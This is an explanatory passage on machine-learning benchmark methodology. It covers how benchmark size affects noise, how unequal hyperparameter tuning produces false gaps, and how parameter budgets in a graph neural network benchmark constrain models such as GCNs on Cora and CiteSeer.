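A harder benchmark also has to be large. The gaps between models are wider on CIFAR-10.1 than on CIFAR-10, but it has only 2,000 images, so noise outweighs them. A larger or harder benchmark doesn't fix unequal tuning, which produced large false gaps on a benchmark with millions of molecules.

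In *Benchmarking Graph Neural Networks*, Dwivedi, Joshi and colleagues (2022) chose 12 medium-sized datasets, none of them Cora, CiteSeer or PubMed, on which models show statistically detectable differences within 12 hours of training. They also held every model to 100,000 trainable weights, or 500,000 in tests of larger and deeper networks. They argue that without such a limit, it is hard to tell whether a gain comes from the design or from extra capacity.

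Giving models equal parameter counts is an easy way to rule out parameter count as the reason one scores higher, but the choice of limit can decide the result. A limit of 100,000 weights would restrict a two-layer GCN to about 69 hidden units on Cora and 26 on CiteSeer, because each hidden unit in the first layer needs a weight for every word feature. The GCN that tied with graph transformers in Luo and colleagues' study had 512 hidden units on Cora and would have exceeded this limit.

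A parameter limit also doesn't control for how well each model is tuned. Dwivedi and colleagues did not search for each model's best hyperparameters because that would have taken too much compute. On CLUSTER, one of their datasets, GatedGCN later gained five points from retuning and added components while staying within a limit of about 500,000 weights.
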